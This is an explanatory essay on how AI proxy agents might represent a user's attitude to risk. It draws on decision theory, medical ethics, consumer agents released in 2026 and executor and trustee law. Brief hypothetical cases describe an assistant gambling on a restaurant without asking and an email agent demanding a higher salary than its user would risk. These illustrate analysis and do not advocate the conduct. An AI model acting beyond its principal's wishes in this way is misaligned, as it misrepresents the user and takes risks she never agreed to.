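# AI Agents That Represent a Person's Attitude to Risk: Design, Calibration and Human Precedents

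## What a proxy agent is and what it must know about its user

A proxy agent is an AI agent that represents one person, its user, and takes risks the way that person would. AI agents are systems that book, buy, write to people and carry out other tasks with little supervision. The idea of a proxy agent comes from work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The user is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. To build a proxy agent, a developer has to find out the user's risk attitude, which is how much weight the user gives to the worse and better possible results of a choice, beyond how good and how likely those results are.

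*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) introduces the problem with two diners, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Restaurant A is new and fashionable but takes no reservations. Restaurant B is mediocre but takes reservations. Both diners value a dinner at A more than twice as highly as a dinner at B, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at A. Nate takes the chance on A, while Kate books a table at B.

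Suppose dinner at B is worth 10 to each of them, dinner at A is worth 22, and an evening spent failing to get a table is worth nothing. Trying for A is then worth 11 on average (half of 22 plus half of 0), against a certain 10 at B. An assistant that always picked the higher average would send both of them to A. Kate would object, though not because she misunderstood the food or the odds. She is risk-averse, meaning she will give up some average payoff for safety. Nate's attitude to risk is harder to infer from this one dinner. He would choose A if he were risk-neutral (indifferent to the spread of results) or risk-seeking (willing to give up average payoff for a chance of more), and he might still choose it if he were slightly cautious, because its average is higher.

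An assistant planning these evenings therefore needs to know what its user values, how likely each result is, and how its user feels about risk. It can often improve on the user's estimate of the odds, for instance by checking how long the queue at A was last Friday, but it has no similar way to check Kate's caution and has to learn that from her.

But Kate may simply value reliability, in which case the two diners never agreed on what the restaurants were worth. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise this objection themselves but keep risk attitudes separate from values, mainly for clarity. The choice isn't very important for designing an assistant, because under either description Kate's ranking of the two restaurants leaves out a fact about her.

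### Three bets with the same average

The standard theory of rational choice ranks options by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer three bets with equal expected utility. The payoffs are in units of value itself, so a preference for one bet over another can't be explained by an extra million meaning less to someone already rich.

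| Bet | Terms | Average | Chance of losing | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fair coin: win 10 or lose 1 | 4.5 | 50% | 1 |
| B | Fair coin: win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001 | 4.5 | 50% | 1,000,001 |
| C | One winning ball in a million: win 5,499,999, otherwise lose 1 | 4.5 | 99.9999% | 1 |

The average for bet B is half of 1,000,010 minus half of 1,000,001, which is 4.5. For bet C it is 5.499999 minus 0.999999, which is also 4.5. An agent that considered only the average would have no reason to prefer any of the three bets and could pick one at random. Hardly anyone would let it, because bet B brings ruin half the time and bet C almost always brings a small loss.

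Adding one more number, the spread of the results, is still not enough to rank the bets for everyone. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 5.5 for bet A, about 5,500 for bet C and about a million for bet B. Some people will rank the bets in that order, from best to worst, but others will find C the worst of the three because they expect never to see the winning ball.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish several reasons people dislike spread. Some people dislike not knowing the odds, which is not an issue with these bets because all the odds are stated. Some ignore very small probabilities, so they treat bet C as a certain loss of 1. Others care more about avoiding the worst results than about gaining the best ones, so they would refuse bet B. Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on this last attitude, partly because they expect it to matter in the decisions people will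 hand to agents and partly because experimenters have studied it most. Economists and philosophers have proposed several competing formulas for it. A designer who records only that a user is "cautious" has not specified which of these attitudes the user has.

### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of giving an AI agent its risk attitude. A proxy agent represents its user, and its developer should design it to reproduce the user's own attitude. Their examples of human proxies include public-relations representatives and the executors of estates. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results. Its developer sets its risk attitude, or narrowly limits it, and users choose from the available options. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to the short list of funds in a workplace retirement plan.

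They compare the two designs on three criteria from earlier work on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues: the agent should benefit its user, the user should control it, and its behaviour should be predictable. Each criterion means something different for each design.

Tools and proxies differ first in what counts as benefiting the user. Suppose Kate's assistant tries for Restaurant A without asking her, and a table is free. The assistant has done well as a tool, because she eats better than she would have at B, but it has failed as a proxy, because a proxy's outcome is good only if it was reached in the way the user would have reached it. A tool's developer looks to best practice and to studies of which strategies work, rather than to how the user would choose. This difference reflects an older dispute in ethics about whether someone who chooses for another person ought to adopt that person's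 risk attitude.

A user controls a tool by making an informed choice between versions of it. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that compares three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. In the conservative portfolio, with 30% in stocks, $10,000 would have grown to $389,519, and the largest loss would have been 14%. In the aggressive one, with 80% in stocks, it would have grown to $892,028, and the largest loss would have been 44.4%. The investor chooses among the three, but Schwab's experts have already ruled out portfolios that are all stocks or all bonds. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk instead of offering her a choice of versions, so her control over it depends on how accurate the copy is.

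The same figures show that copying a saver's choices faithfully can leave her worse off. If she takes the safe option every time, she will very probably retire with much less money, which may be what she fears most. Financial advisers commonly deal with this by offering packages of investments instead of letting clients choose each one. A proxy that deferred to her on every decision would repeat her short-term caution until she retired. It is unclear whether that would still count as deferring to her, since she is also cautious about her old age.

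The tool's clearest advantage is predictability. Its developer can run it many times and publish the record. For a menu of travel assistants, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. A proxy fitted to one user has no comparable record, because nobody else has the same one. Its user can foresee what it will do only if the fit is good and she knows herself well. If Kate has never sold a house, for example, she may not know how long she would hold out for a better offer, so even a proxy that matched her perfectly could surprise her.

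Real products need not sit at either end. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, in order of growing developer influence:

1. The agent defers to the user completely.
2. The agent defers to the user but refuses attitudes that its developer considers unreasonable.
3. The agent starts from a default, and the user's behaviour can shift it part of the way.
4. The agent takes on the attitude common in the user's demographic group.
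5. The user chooses from a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.
6. The developer fixes the attitude separately for each context, so that an agent handling investments is more cautious than one booking restaurants.
7. The developer fixes one attitude for everyone and everything.

Only the first two aim at a full copy of the individual user. The fourth is a halfway case because it uses facts about the user but would treat Nate and Kate alike if they were the same age and lived on the same street.

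### What makes something a representative

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish representatives from tools. A representative conveys the client's views and interests, and other people treat what it does as done in the client's place. Lawyers and personal assistants are representatives in this sense, but doctors and travel agents are not, because they provide a service without speaking for the client. A representative has a duty of faithfulness, which means acting as the client would act.

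Their AI example is an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings for its user, perhaps without telling anyone that it is an AI. Sending an email can be a gamble. For example, if the assistant answers a job offer by demanding a much higher salary, the employer will conclude that the user is willing to risk losing the job. If the user would never have taken that risk, the assistant has misrepresented her, even if the employer agrees to the salary. A route planner that picks a road with a small chance of a long delay doesn't misrepresent the driver in this way, because nobody reads the route as a statement about the driver.

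Faithfulness also requires more than a chance match between the agent's attitude to risk and the user's. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the agent's attitude may have to come from the user's through some causal link, so that others can reasonably treat it as representing the user's. An agent set to "moderate" by default might behave exactly as a moderate user would. But it would behave the same way if the user became more cautious after losing her job, and in that sense it never represented her. Calibration is the process that creates the causal link.

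### Personal agents in late 2026

In 2024 such assistants were mostly a prospect. Two large companies now sell them to the general public.

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on AI agents, on September 29, 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan; personal accounts had previously needed a plan starting at $100 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). In the United States, a Dot on either plan can make purchases for its user, who approves each one. Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Meta launched Muse, also in the United States, three weeks before Dots, and it is free for most uses. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can fill out forms, negotiate on a person's behalf and get a better price for a used car.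 It asks before sending an email or buying something.

Both companies describe these products as something like proxies. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says Dots "get things done your way", and *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's description of a Dot as "an extension of you". In an essay cited in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". These advertising claims are weak evidence of how either agent weighs a risk. Meta's own examples of what Muse remembers are a saved recipe and friends' dietary restrictions. These are facts about tastes and circumstances, not about attitudes to risk, such as whether the owner of the car would take $9,000 today or hold out for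 a possible $10,000.

The approval step stops the agent from spending money against the user's will, but many of the risky choices come earlier. Keverenge describes a user who gives a Dot a budget and a list of requirements for an apartment and leaves it to watch the listings. Suppose a decent flat turns up on Monday. If the agent passes over it to wait for a better one, the user has nothing to approve, and the flat may be gone by Thursday. A seller's agent takes the same kind of gamble when it turns down a first offer.

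### Calibration and the case for the tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, produced the three papers of *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* with a grant from OpenAI. The first is about how an agent's risk attitude should relate to its user's, the second about what developers owe to users and to everyone else, and the third about whether anyone can in practice fit an agent to a particular person. Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote them because recent work on aligning agents had not explicitly addressed attitudes to risk.

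The third paper divides calibration into three steps, and an error in any of them carries through to the agent's choice. A developer first gathers evidence from the user, such as past behaviour, answers to questions or choices between gambles. The developer then fits a model of the risk attitude that would produce that evidence, and the agent uses the model to choose. For Kate, the developer might collect her past bookings and estimate from them how much average enjoyment she gives up for certainty, and the agent would apply that estimate to a choice between flights.

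Clatterbuck and colleagues tentatively favor the tool. People's actual behavior is a more valid sign of their risk attitude than their choices in hypothetical gambles, and their general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their choices among lotteries. The best evidence a developer can expect is therefore coarse and rests largely on self-report. With such evidence, they argue, sorting users into ready-made risk classes, such as "cautious" or "average", may work better than training an agent to learn each user's attitude.

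This argument is about data, and it leaves open whether a faithful proxy would be worth having if someone could build one. The data may also have changed since 2024. A personal agent with access to its user's inbox can see years of real purchases and bookings, the kind of evidence Clatterbuck and colleagues considered more valid than hypothetical choices. But it is still hard to infer a risk attitude from these records, because a booking at Restaurant B could mean that Kate is cautious or that she likes the food.

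## Whether to adopt another person's risk attitude when deciding for them

Even if a developer could infer perfectly from Kate's bookings how cautious she is, it would still be unclear whether her assistant should be equally cautious on her behalf. Philosophers have debated the general question since the mid-2010s, mostly with doctors, relatives and policymakers in mind. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) uses a medical example to set out the main positions.

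A patient with a life-threatening condition has to choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. Neither treatment affects her quality of life, and she values each remaining year equally. Treatment 2 shortens her life by 1.8 years on average, so she chooses it if she is risk-neutral. If she would rather not risk losing 18 years, she chooses Treatment 1, which shortens her life by about ten weeks more on average.

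A growing number of decision theorists think both patients are rational. Some philosophers hold instead that a rational person chooses the option with the best average outcome, and that the cautious patient is therefore making a mistake. The dispute about choosing for others is most interesting if both patients are rational, because then the facts about the treatments and the value of the years don't determine which treatment to choose.

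Now suppose the patient's daughter has to choose for her. Thoma assumes that the daughter knows her mother's risk attitude and agrees with her about the odds and the value of each year. The remaining question is which risk attitude the daughter should use, and there are three main views. The deferential view is that she should use her mother's. The permissive view is that she may use any reasonable one, including her own. The required view is that an outside standard determines the attitude, regardless of her own or her mother's.

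| View | Cautious patient | Risk-neutral patient |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| Permissive | Either | Either |
| Required, with risk neutrality as the standard | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |
| Required, with caution as the standard | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |

Health economists already use the approach in the third row on a large scale. They measure treatments in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year of poor health for less than a year of good health, and often compare treatments by the average number gained or lost. This means choosing for every patient as if she were risk-neutral.

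Thoma allows that the right view may depend on the kind of decision. The daughter is making a choice that would normally be her mother's, while a health minister deciding which projects to fund is not taking over a decision from any particular patient. The daughter therefore probably has a stronger reason to defer to the other person's attitude to risk. Most of what a personal AI agent does is like the daughter's case, because the agent makes choices its user would otherwise make, such as Kate's dinner booking.

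### Interests and autonomy

Intuition doesn't settle whether we must defer to another person's risk attitude when deciding for them. Thoma quotes two philosophers, Lara Buchak of Princeton, who finds it intuitive that we have to defer, and Luc Bovens, who was at the London School of Economics when he wrote on the subject and finds it perfectly reasonable not to. Defenders of deference have therefore developed two main arguments.

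One argument is that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are good for them. On this view, Treatment 1 is in the cautious patient's interest but not in the risk-neutral patient's, even though they value the years in the same way. Anyone whose job is to serve a patient's interests therefore has to use that patient's risk attitude.

Some early studies of possible HIV cures appear to expose participants to more medical risk than the likely benefit justifies, yet people volunteer. A researcher who judged the studies by their average outcome would feel obliged to turn the volunteers away. Buchak's *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (2016) uses recent decision theory to question that obligation. If a rational person need not choose by the average outcome, a volunteer who gives great weight to the small chance of a cure may be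 choosing rationally.

The other argument is based on autonomy. People are entitled to run their own lives, so someone deciding for the patient should choose as she would have chosen, except perhaps where her choice would clearly damage her own interests. The daughter can accept this argument without believing that Treatment 1 is better for her mother. It is also the more natural argument for proxies, because someone who accepts that role seems to take on an obligation to follow any specific instructions that come with it.

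### Extra caution on someone else's behalf

In *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (2014), Bovens denies that a decision-maker has a duty to defer to the affected person's attitude to risk. His decision-maker is a social planner, but the argument applies to each affected person separately. Suppose someone has an even chance of a well-being of 16 or 4 and, fully informed and thinking clearly about her own interests, would be equally happy with a certain 10. These numbers already reflect her attitude to risk. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve hold that the planner then has strong reason not to prefer the certain 10 on her behalf.

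Bovens thinks the planner may be more cautious than the person she is deciding for, and he gives a formula for the extra caution. At one setting, the planner takes the square root of each level of well-being, averages the roots and squares the result. For a gamble with equal chances of 16 and 4, the roots are 4 and 2, their average is 3, and the planner considers the gamble no better than a certain 9. The planner would therefore exchange the gamble for a certain 9.5, which the person would turn down. Weaker settings bring the figure closer to 10, the gamble's average, and stronger ones bring it closer to 4, the worst result.

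Bovens defends this caution by arguing that people can accept losing a gamble they chose for themselves, but good people find it harder to shake off a loss they brought on somebody else. A planner may therefore tell people that she understands why they would take the risk, and would perhaps take it in their place, but can't let "such bad outcomes happen on my watch". Bovens considers this caution permissible but not obligatory.

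Thoma doubts that the planner's feelings of guilt can justify choosing more cautiously than the other person would. The natural way to allow for the guilt is to count it among the bad results of the gamble, but then the planner is no longer choosing purely for the other person. Bovens must therefore mean that the guilt is a sign that the risk attitude is the planner's to choose. But then it is unclear why she may only choose a more cautious one, since a bold planner could make the same argument about a missed opportunity.

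That reply sounds quite reasonable in some cases. Lisa Hecht, in the talk *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (2021), argued that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for another person even though its average result is worse. Thoma reports that Hecht has in mind people who lack a minimally decent life but might reach one through a gamble. Hecht meant this for people whose risk attitude is unknown, but a planner could also say that she can't leave someone she is responsible for without any chance of a decent life.

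Bovens could answer that people feel much worse about harm they caused than about a gain they failed to secure. That is psychologically plausible, but it makes the argument depend on who is deciding, so the argument applies poorly to software. Even if AI agents have feelings, few savers would accept a smaller pension to protect them from regret. A developer would need another reason to build in extra caution, such as the possibility that the agent has misjudged its user.

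### Caution as a means and caution as an end

Thoma argues that the dispute depends on what a risk attitude is. It might be instrumental, as Buchak holds. On this view, people can rationally pursue their ends in several ways when results are uncertain, and a risk attitude is a person's way of choosing among them. Or it might be intrinsic, meaning that people value some features of gambles for their own sake. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley treat risk attitudes as desires about chances, of the same kind as desires about results. Paul Weirich treats risk aversion as a dislike of riskiness itself.

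The two readings differ when a gamble turns out well. Suppose a cautious client has $100,000 in savings and would choose a deposit certain to earn $3,000. Her adviser instead buys a fund with a 70% chance of gaining $20,000 and a 30% chance of losing $20,000, for an average gain of $8,000. The fund happens to go up. To isolate her attitude to risk, assume that each dollar matters equally to her.

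If her caution was only a means to other ends, the adviser served those ends completely. She would have chosen differently, but she has $17,000 more than the deposit would have given her and has lost nothing she cared about. If she valued safety for its own sake, she did lose something, because for a year she faced a 30% chance of a large loss, and she objected to that risk whatever the outcome.

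Most people will probably feel that the client has a complaint either way, perhaps because they imagine the adviser ignoring her instructions. A bold client could make the same complaint about an adviser who put her money in a deposit against her wishes. It is better to imagine that the cautious client gave her adviser full discretion. Then, on the instrumental reading, it is hard to find anything to complain about, even if the fund falls. She is $20,000 poorer, but the adviser pursued her ends in a reasonable way. Clatterbuck and colleagues set a stricter standard for proxies, which requires a good result to come about in the way the user would have chosen. By that standard, the adviser failed even when the fund rose. The standard is easy to defend if caution is an end, but much harder to defend if caution is only a means.

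On the intrinsic reading, every standard argument for deference applies to risk attitudes. A daughter who should respect her mother's wishes about results has no reason to ignore her wishes about chances. On the instrumental reading, the argument from interests fails, because what is good for a person depends on her ends, and a reasonable gamble can serve those as well as a safe choice. This is a problem for Buchak, because she reads risk attitudes as instrumental and Thoma also cites her for the argument from interests. In an unpublished 2021 handout, Buchak and Jacob Nebel instead held that when reasonable risk attitudes support different answers about which of two gambles is better for a person, there is no fact about which is better for her, whatever her own attitude is.

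The argument from autonomy might still hold, since people may have a right to decide how others pursue ends on their behalf, as well as what those ends are. Thoma tests this with a shopper who faces two identical heads of lettuce and always takes the one on the left. The habit is a way of pursuing the end of eating lettuce, but handing the shopper the one on the right wouldn't be disrespectful. If caution is a habit of that sort, overriding it isn't disrespectful either.

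Caution does seem to matter more to people than trivial preferences, such as where a lettuce is placed. It may be part of a person's character and of how she sees herself. Buchak and Dylan Murray have compared risk attitudes to resolutions, in which people decide how to weigh better and worse possible outcomes. But the usual reason for keeping a resolution is that doing so is part of governing oneself, and it isn't clear that this gives other people a reason to keep it when they decide for that person.

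### When a cautious person wants a bolder representative

A person wants her representative to pursue her goals, but she may not want it done the way she would do it herself. Thoma imagines a cautious person who would like, or at least tolerate, someone more daring acting for her. For example, a man who accepts the first offer for his car because haggling makes him nervous may want an agent precisely because it will hold out for more. An agent that copied his earlier sales would accept the first offer too.

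The example is a problem for any simple rule of deference, though it doesn't show that his attitudes are irrelevant. The agent that holds out for a better price is still following his wishes about how an agent should behave, which differ from how he behaves himself. A developer would therefore have to find out both how cautious a user is and whether she wants her agent to share that caution. Her past choices are evidence of how cautious she is, but may be very weak evidence of what she wants from her agent.

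A person's past choices also do not show whether caution is a means or an end for her. It may be both, and Thoma notes that a duty to defer might then apply to one and not the other, although the two would be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, Kate's booking at Restaurant B could reflect a dislike of gambling on dinner in itself, or just a habit of choosing a safe way to get a meal.

### Deference in medicine

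In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (2023), Nicholas Makins argues that doctors should defer to their patients' risk attitudes, and he tries to do so without deciding what kind of thing a risk attitude is. In his example, a doctor can't tell which of two invented diseases a patient has: examplitis, which is mostly harmless, or caseopathy, which is disabling. The only treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis and always has unpleasant side effects. Treating the patient guarantees a middling result, with side effects but no serious symptoms, while withholding treatment leads to either the best result or the worst. A cautious patient may prefer treatment for that reason alone, and a cautious doctor may want to treat a patient who would rather take the chance. This conflict matters in practice because several studies Makins cites found that doctors' own risk attitudes affect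 their clinical decisions.

Doctors already accept that the patient decides how bad the side effects would be for her. Makins argues that the same reasons support deferring to her attitude to risk. Respecting a patient's autonomy means coming as close as possible to the decision she would make, which depends partly on her risk attitude. Doctors also have a duty to promote her well-being. On one theory, well-being is getting what one prefers, and on another, a person's preferences are good evidence of what would benefit her. Patients have preferences about risks as well as results, so either theory supports deferring to both.

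Makins sees two difficulties with adopting a patient's risk attitude. First, if Buchak is right that risk attitudes are purely instrumental, they may be like other features of how people decide, which no one expects a doctor to imitate. Some patients agonise, others decide in a moment, and some write lists of pros and cons. Second, patients may dislike their own risk attitudes. Makins imagines one patient who always plays safe and wishes she didn't, because she can see what she has lost by it, and another who gambles habitually but considers his own gambling foolhardy. It would be strange for a doctor to copy a trait that the patient wants to be rid of.

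Makins proposes that doctors should defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection, which may differ from the one she shows. This resolves the cases of the two patients. It also weakens the objection from Buchak's theory, because people can have desires about their risk attitudes even if those attitudes aren't themselves desires. Makins compares the patients to a smoker who is trying to quit and badly wants a cigarette. Giving him one satisfies a desire, but hardly anyone would say that it serves his interests or respects his considered wishes.

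The refinement comes close to covering Thoma's case of the bolder representative, but does not quite do so. Makins's first patient wishes she were bolder herself, whereas the nervous seller may be content to be nervous and want only his agent to be bold. His wish seems more relevant to a proxy agent, because it is about the agent.

Some of the writers who responded to Makins in the same journal thought he deferred too much. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) raises the possibility of an objective measure of health that could conflict with what a patient prefers. It accepts that patients' preferences should guide treatment, but rejects the idea that a doctor should decide as if she were the patient. The objection has more force for an agent that manages a pension than for one that books restaurants, which has no equivalent of health to protect.

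*Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) points out that doctors in the United Kingdom usually offer a range of reasonable options, discuss them and obtain consent, rather than giving or withholding treatment on their own authority. Makins's proposal then applies only to drawing up the range, when the doctor should consider the patient's risk attitude. This narrower proposal still matters, because a patient can't choose an option that the doctor left out.

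Mental illness makes endorsement harder to apply. Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder judge their own behaviour excessive, so they resemble Makins's two patients. But *When uncertainty is a symptom* argues that recent research leaves it uncertain whether, and how far, their attitudes to risk are irrational in a way that should exclude those attitudes from a doctor's decision. *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk* (2023) raises another worry about deference, that a doctor who regards a patient as cautious may stop asking what she wants and why.

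Critics also attacked the idea of endorsement itself. Doctors would struggle to find out what a patient thinks of her own risk attitude, especially if she is unconscious or has never discussed it. She might also have views about those views, and there is no obvious level at which to stop. Many people never reflect on their caution, so if only endorsed attitudes count, a doctor could set aside what they plainly want, which is an odd result for a theory directed against paternalism.

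Makins replied to the commentaries later that year, concentrating on whether his view defers too much or too little and on how doctors could learn what they need to know. On the first issue, he raised the familiar problem that theories which tie well-being or autonomy too closely to people's actual preferences have to deal with preferences that seem plainly bad for the people who hold them. That problem is real, but it doesn't settle what to do for patients who have never reflected on their attitude to risk. For them, it is probably sensible to use the attitude they show until they disown it. On the second issue, Makins had already suggested in the original article that medicine could learn from financial planning and other fields that measure risk attitudes. Those methods would have to be extended, because asking a client how she feels about losses doesn't establish whether she is content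 to feel that way.

### Fairness between people and fairness within one life

Zhou's Princeton thesis *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (2026) argues that once a patient's risk attitude is known, deferring to it is the only appropriate response. The thesis applies the debate to the regulation of AI in medical treatment. Its conclusion is stronger than Thoma's, and it needs to account for the cautious person who wants a bolder representative.

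Buchak has meanwhile been working on a more general theory. Her Jack Smart Lecture, *Taking Risks for Others*, given at the Australian National University in July 2026, began with a puzzle about people whose risk attitude is unknown. Most of us think it wrong to expose such a person to a risk without her consent, but permissible to deny her the chance of an equally large benefit. Buchak explains this by comparing the choice of a gamble for one person to the division of benefits and burdens among several, with the person's possible futures in place of the separate people. Someone who thinks the worst-off have a special claim when benefits and burdens are divided can then give special weight to a person's worst possible future when choosing a gamble for her.

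Thoma had objected to an earlier version of this idea. If concern for a person's worst possible future justifies caution when her attitude to risk is unknown, it should also justify caution when she is known to be bold, so there would be no duty to defer to her boldness. In a conference talk three weeks before the lecture, Buchak (2026) proposed a single schema for both situations and described several ways to fill it in, including the one she prefers.

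Anyone defending a version that keeps deference has to explain why knowing a person's attitude to risk changes what she can claim in her worst possible future. Consent might explain it, since a woman who accepts a gamble has agreed to it on behalf of whichever future she ends up in, whereas a citizen whose government takes from him to give to another may never have agreed. But an agent can know its user's attitude without having her consent. If it works out from her inbox that she likes to gamble, she still has not agreed to let it gamble for her.

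## Executors, trustees and holders of a power of attorney

An executor winds up a dead person's affairs. Clatterbuck and colleagues name executors as a human example of proxies, and the example fits in that an executor acts in the dead person's place and carries out their instructions. But an executor usually has no legal duty to take risks as the dead person would have.

### The executor's job

An executor's authority usually comes from the will, which names her, and from a court, which confirms her appointment. She then collects the dead person's property, which can mean tracing bank accounts, claiming on insurance and valuing a house. She pays the taxes and debts before distributing what is left to the people named in the will. Finally, she gives the beneficiaries, and the court if it requires one, an account of what she received and spent.

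An executor's work can take months or years, and the property can gain or lose value in the meantime. The executor may have to decide whether to sell shares now or wait, or whether to take the first offer for the house. If the dead person had an unfinished lawsuit, the executor also has to decide whether to settle it.

Many American states base their rules on the Uniform Probate Code, a model law on wills and estates. Maine's version of the main provision on executors, *§3-703. General duties; relation and liability to persons interested in estate*, requires an executor to settle the estate under the will and the probate code, as quickly and efficiently as the estate's best interests allow. She must use her powers in the best interests of the successors, the people who will receive the property. She must also respect the rights of creditors with valid claims, the surviving spouse, dependent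 children and sometimes a child whom the will omits. The dead person may have wanted to leave some of these people nothing.

An executor takes the dead man's place in one respect, since she can bring or defend most lawsuits that he could have just before he died. But when she decides whether to risk a trial, she has to consider what is good for his successors, even if he would have fought every case to the end.

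Executors in Maine must meet the same standard of care as trustees, who hold property for the benefit of other people, often for decades. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-703* has the same rule. The California Legislature's *Probate Code section 9600* requires an executor to use ordinary care and diligence, judged by the circumstances of the particular estate. English law also treats executors much like trustees. The UK Parliament's *Trustee Act 2000* (2000) requires both to use reasonable care and skill when they invest, and holds professionals to a higher standard than amateurs. None of these standards depends on how the dead person felt about risk.

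### From the prudent man to the prudent investor

The American standard for how trustees invest goes back to *Harvard College v. Amory*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1830. Two trustees had put a dead man's money into manufacturing and insurance shares, and the shares had fallen. Harvard and a hospital, which were due to receive the money after his widow's death, sued for the loss. The court sided with the trustees, reasoning that no investment is entirely safe. A trustee had only to act faithfully and use sound discretion, as prudent people do when they invest their own money for the long term rather than speculate. The court told trustees to consider "the probable income, as well as the probable safety of the capital".

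Even in 1830, then, the model for a trustee was an imagined prudent person rather than the man who had left the money. New York's highest court was stricter in *King v. Talbot* (1869), a case described in Ashmore Law's *The Uniform Prudent Investor Act*. Charles King had died in 1845, leaving $15,000 to each of his three children, who later sued his executor over how the executor had invested it. For generations afterwards, New York trustees had to keep largely to government bonds and mortgages unless the will or trust gave them more freedom.

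The American Bankers Association sponsored a model statute in 1942 to write the *Amory* standard into law, and the Uniform Probate Code adopted a version of it in 1969. The 1969 version compared the trustee to a prudent person handling someone else's property, whereas the court in 1830 had looked at how prudent people handle their own. The difference can matter because many people who would gamble with their own savings would refuse to do so with a neighbour's. This reluctance is close to the extra caution that Bovens defends.

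Begleiter's *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act* finds that the fundamentals of the rule changed little between 1830 and 1990, then changed very quickly. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, another model law, is the main result. A trustee must now have an overall strategy whose risk and return objectives reasonably suit the trust, and courts judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. According to Stimmel Law, a California firm, modern theories of risk and return replaced a ban on speculative investment that had lasted more than 150 years. A small holding in a risky company may now be prudent if the rest of the portfolio is sound.

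England moved in the same direction. Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes a change from judging assets one at a time to judging the portfolio as a whole. The Trustee Act requires trustees to consider whether an investment suits the trust and how far the trust needs to diversify its investments.

These rules seem to refer to attitudes to risk. Ryan's *Sponsor Statement for House Bill 321*, from Alaska, describes a trustee who invests with care, skill and caution in the light of objectives and "risk tolerance". But risk tolerance here largely means how much loss someone can afford. Palisades Hudson, a firm of financial advisers, contrasts a trust that must provide cash for a surviving spouse with one that builds up wealth for a child who already has plenty. The first has less tolerance for risk, even if the spouse likes to gamble, because a large loss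 could leave her unable to pay her bills. The trustee learns from this what the money is worth to her, but very little about her attitude to risk and nothing about that of the person who set up the trust.

### A speculator's estate

Suppose a man who speculated all his life dies owning $1 million of shares in a single mining company and owing $300,000. His will leaves everything to his two daughters and gives no instructions about investments. Settling the estate will take a year, during which the shares are equally likely to double or to lose 80% of their value. Their expected value at the end of the year is $1.1 million, and he would certainly have kept them.

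The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, ignoring interest and taxes.

| Executor's choice | Creditors if shares double | Creditors if shares fall | Daughters if shares double | Daughters if shares fall | Daughters' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the shares | 300 | 200 | 1,700 | 0 | 850 |
| Sell enough to pay the debts and keep the rest | 300 | 300 | 1,400 | 140 | 770 |
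| Sell all the shares | 300 | 300 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

Keeping all the shares gives the daughters the most on average, but partly at the expense of the creditors, who have an even chance of losing $100,000 and no chance of gaining. The speculator could take this sort of gamble while he was alive and paying his bills. His executor has to pay the debts before the daughters get anything, so she should sell at least $300,000 of shares promptly.

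That leaves $700,000 of shares, and only the daughters now stand to gain or lose. A prudent investor would normally diversify. If the $700,000 were split equally among ten mining companies with the same odds as the first, and their shares rose and fell independently, the average result would still be $770,000, but the chance of ending with only $140,000 would fall from one in two to one in 1,024. Real mining shares tend to fall together, so the benefit would be smaller.

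Diversifying in this way doesn't lower the average return, but the speculator might still have rejected it because it reduces the chance of doubling the money from one in two to one in 1,024. A risk-neutral person wouldn't care either way, and a cautious person would be glad to diversify. An executor who diversifies therefore applies an outside standard that conflicts with a risk-seeking attitude.

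The executor may not need to run the portfolio for long. In Maine, she must consider how long distributing the estate will probably take, and she may give the daughters the shares themselves if that is in their best interests. One daughter could then sell her half while the other kept hers. If the daughters agree in writing on an investment manager for the part of the estate they share, the executor may rely on the manager's advice and isn't liable for the investments' performance. The daughters' choice of adviser can therefore replace the executor's judgment, but their father's habits don't carry comparable weight.

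An executor who simply keeps a dead person's shares takes a legal risk. In *Matter of Janes* (1997), New York's highest court held a bank liable for keeping an estate's large concentration of Eastman Kodak shares while the price fell. The dead man had chosen the shares himself, but the bank still had to consider whether they suited the estate.

Now suppose the speculator had ordered his executor to keep the mining shares for his daughters. The creditors still come first, so she may have to sell some of the shares. Otherwise the order changes her duties, because the prudent investor rule is a default that a person making a will or trust can expand, restrict or remove. The Trustee Act likewise lets him restrict the power to invest and even exclude the statutory duty of care. If the remaining shares collapse, the daughters will find it much harder to blame the executor for keeping them.

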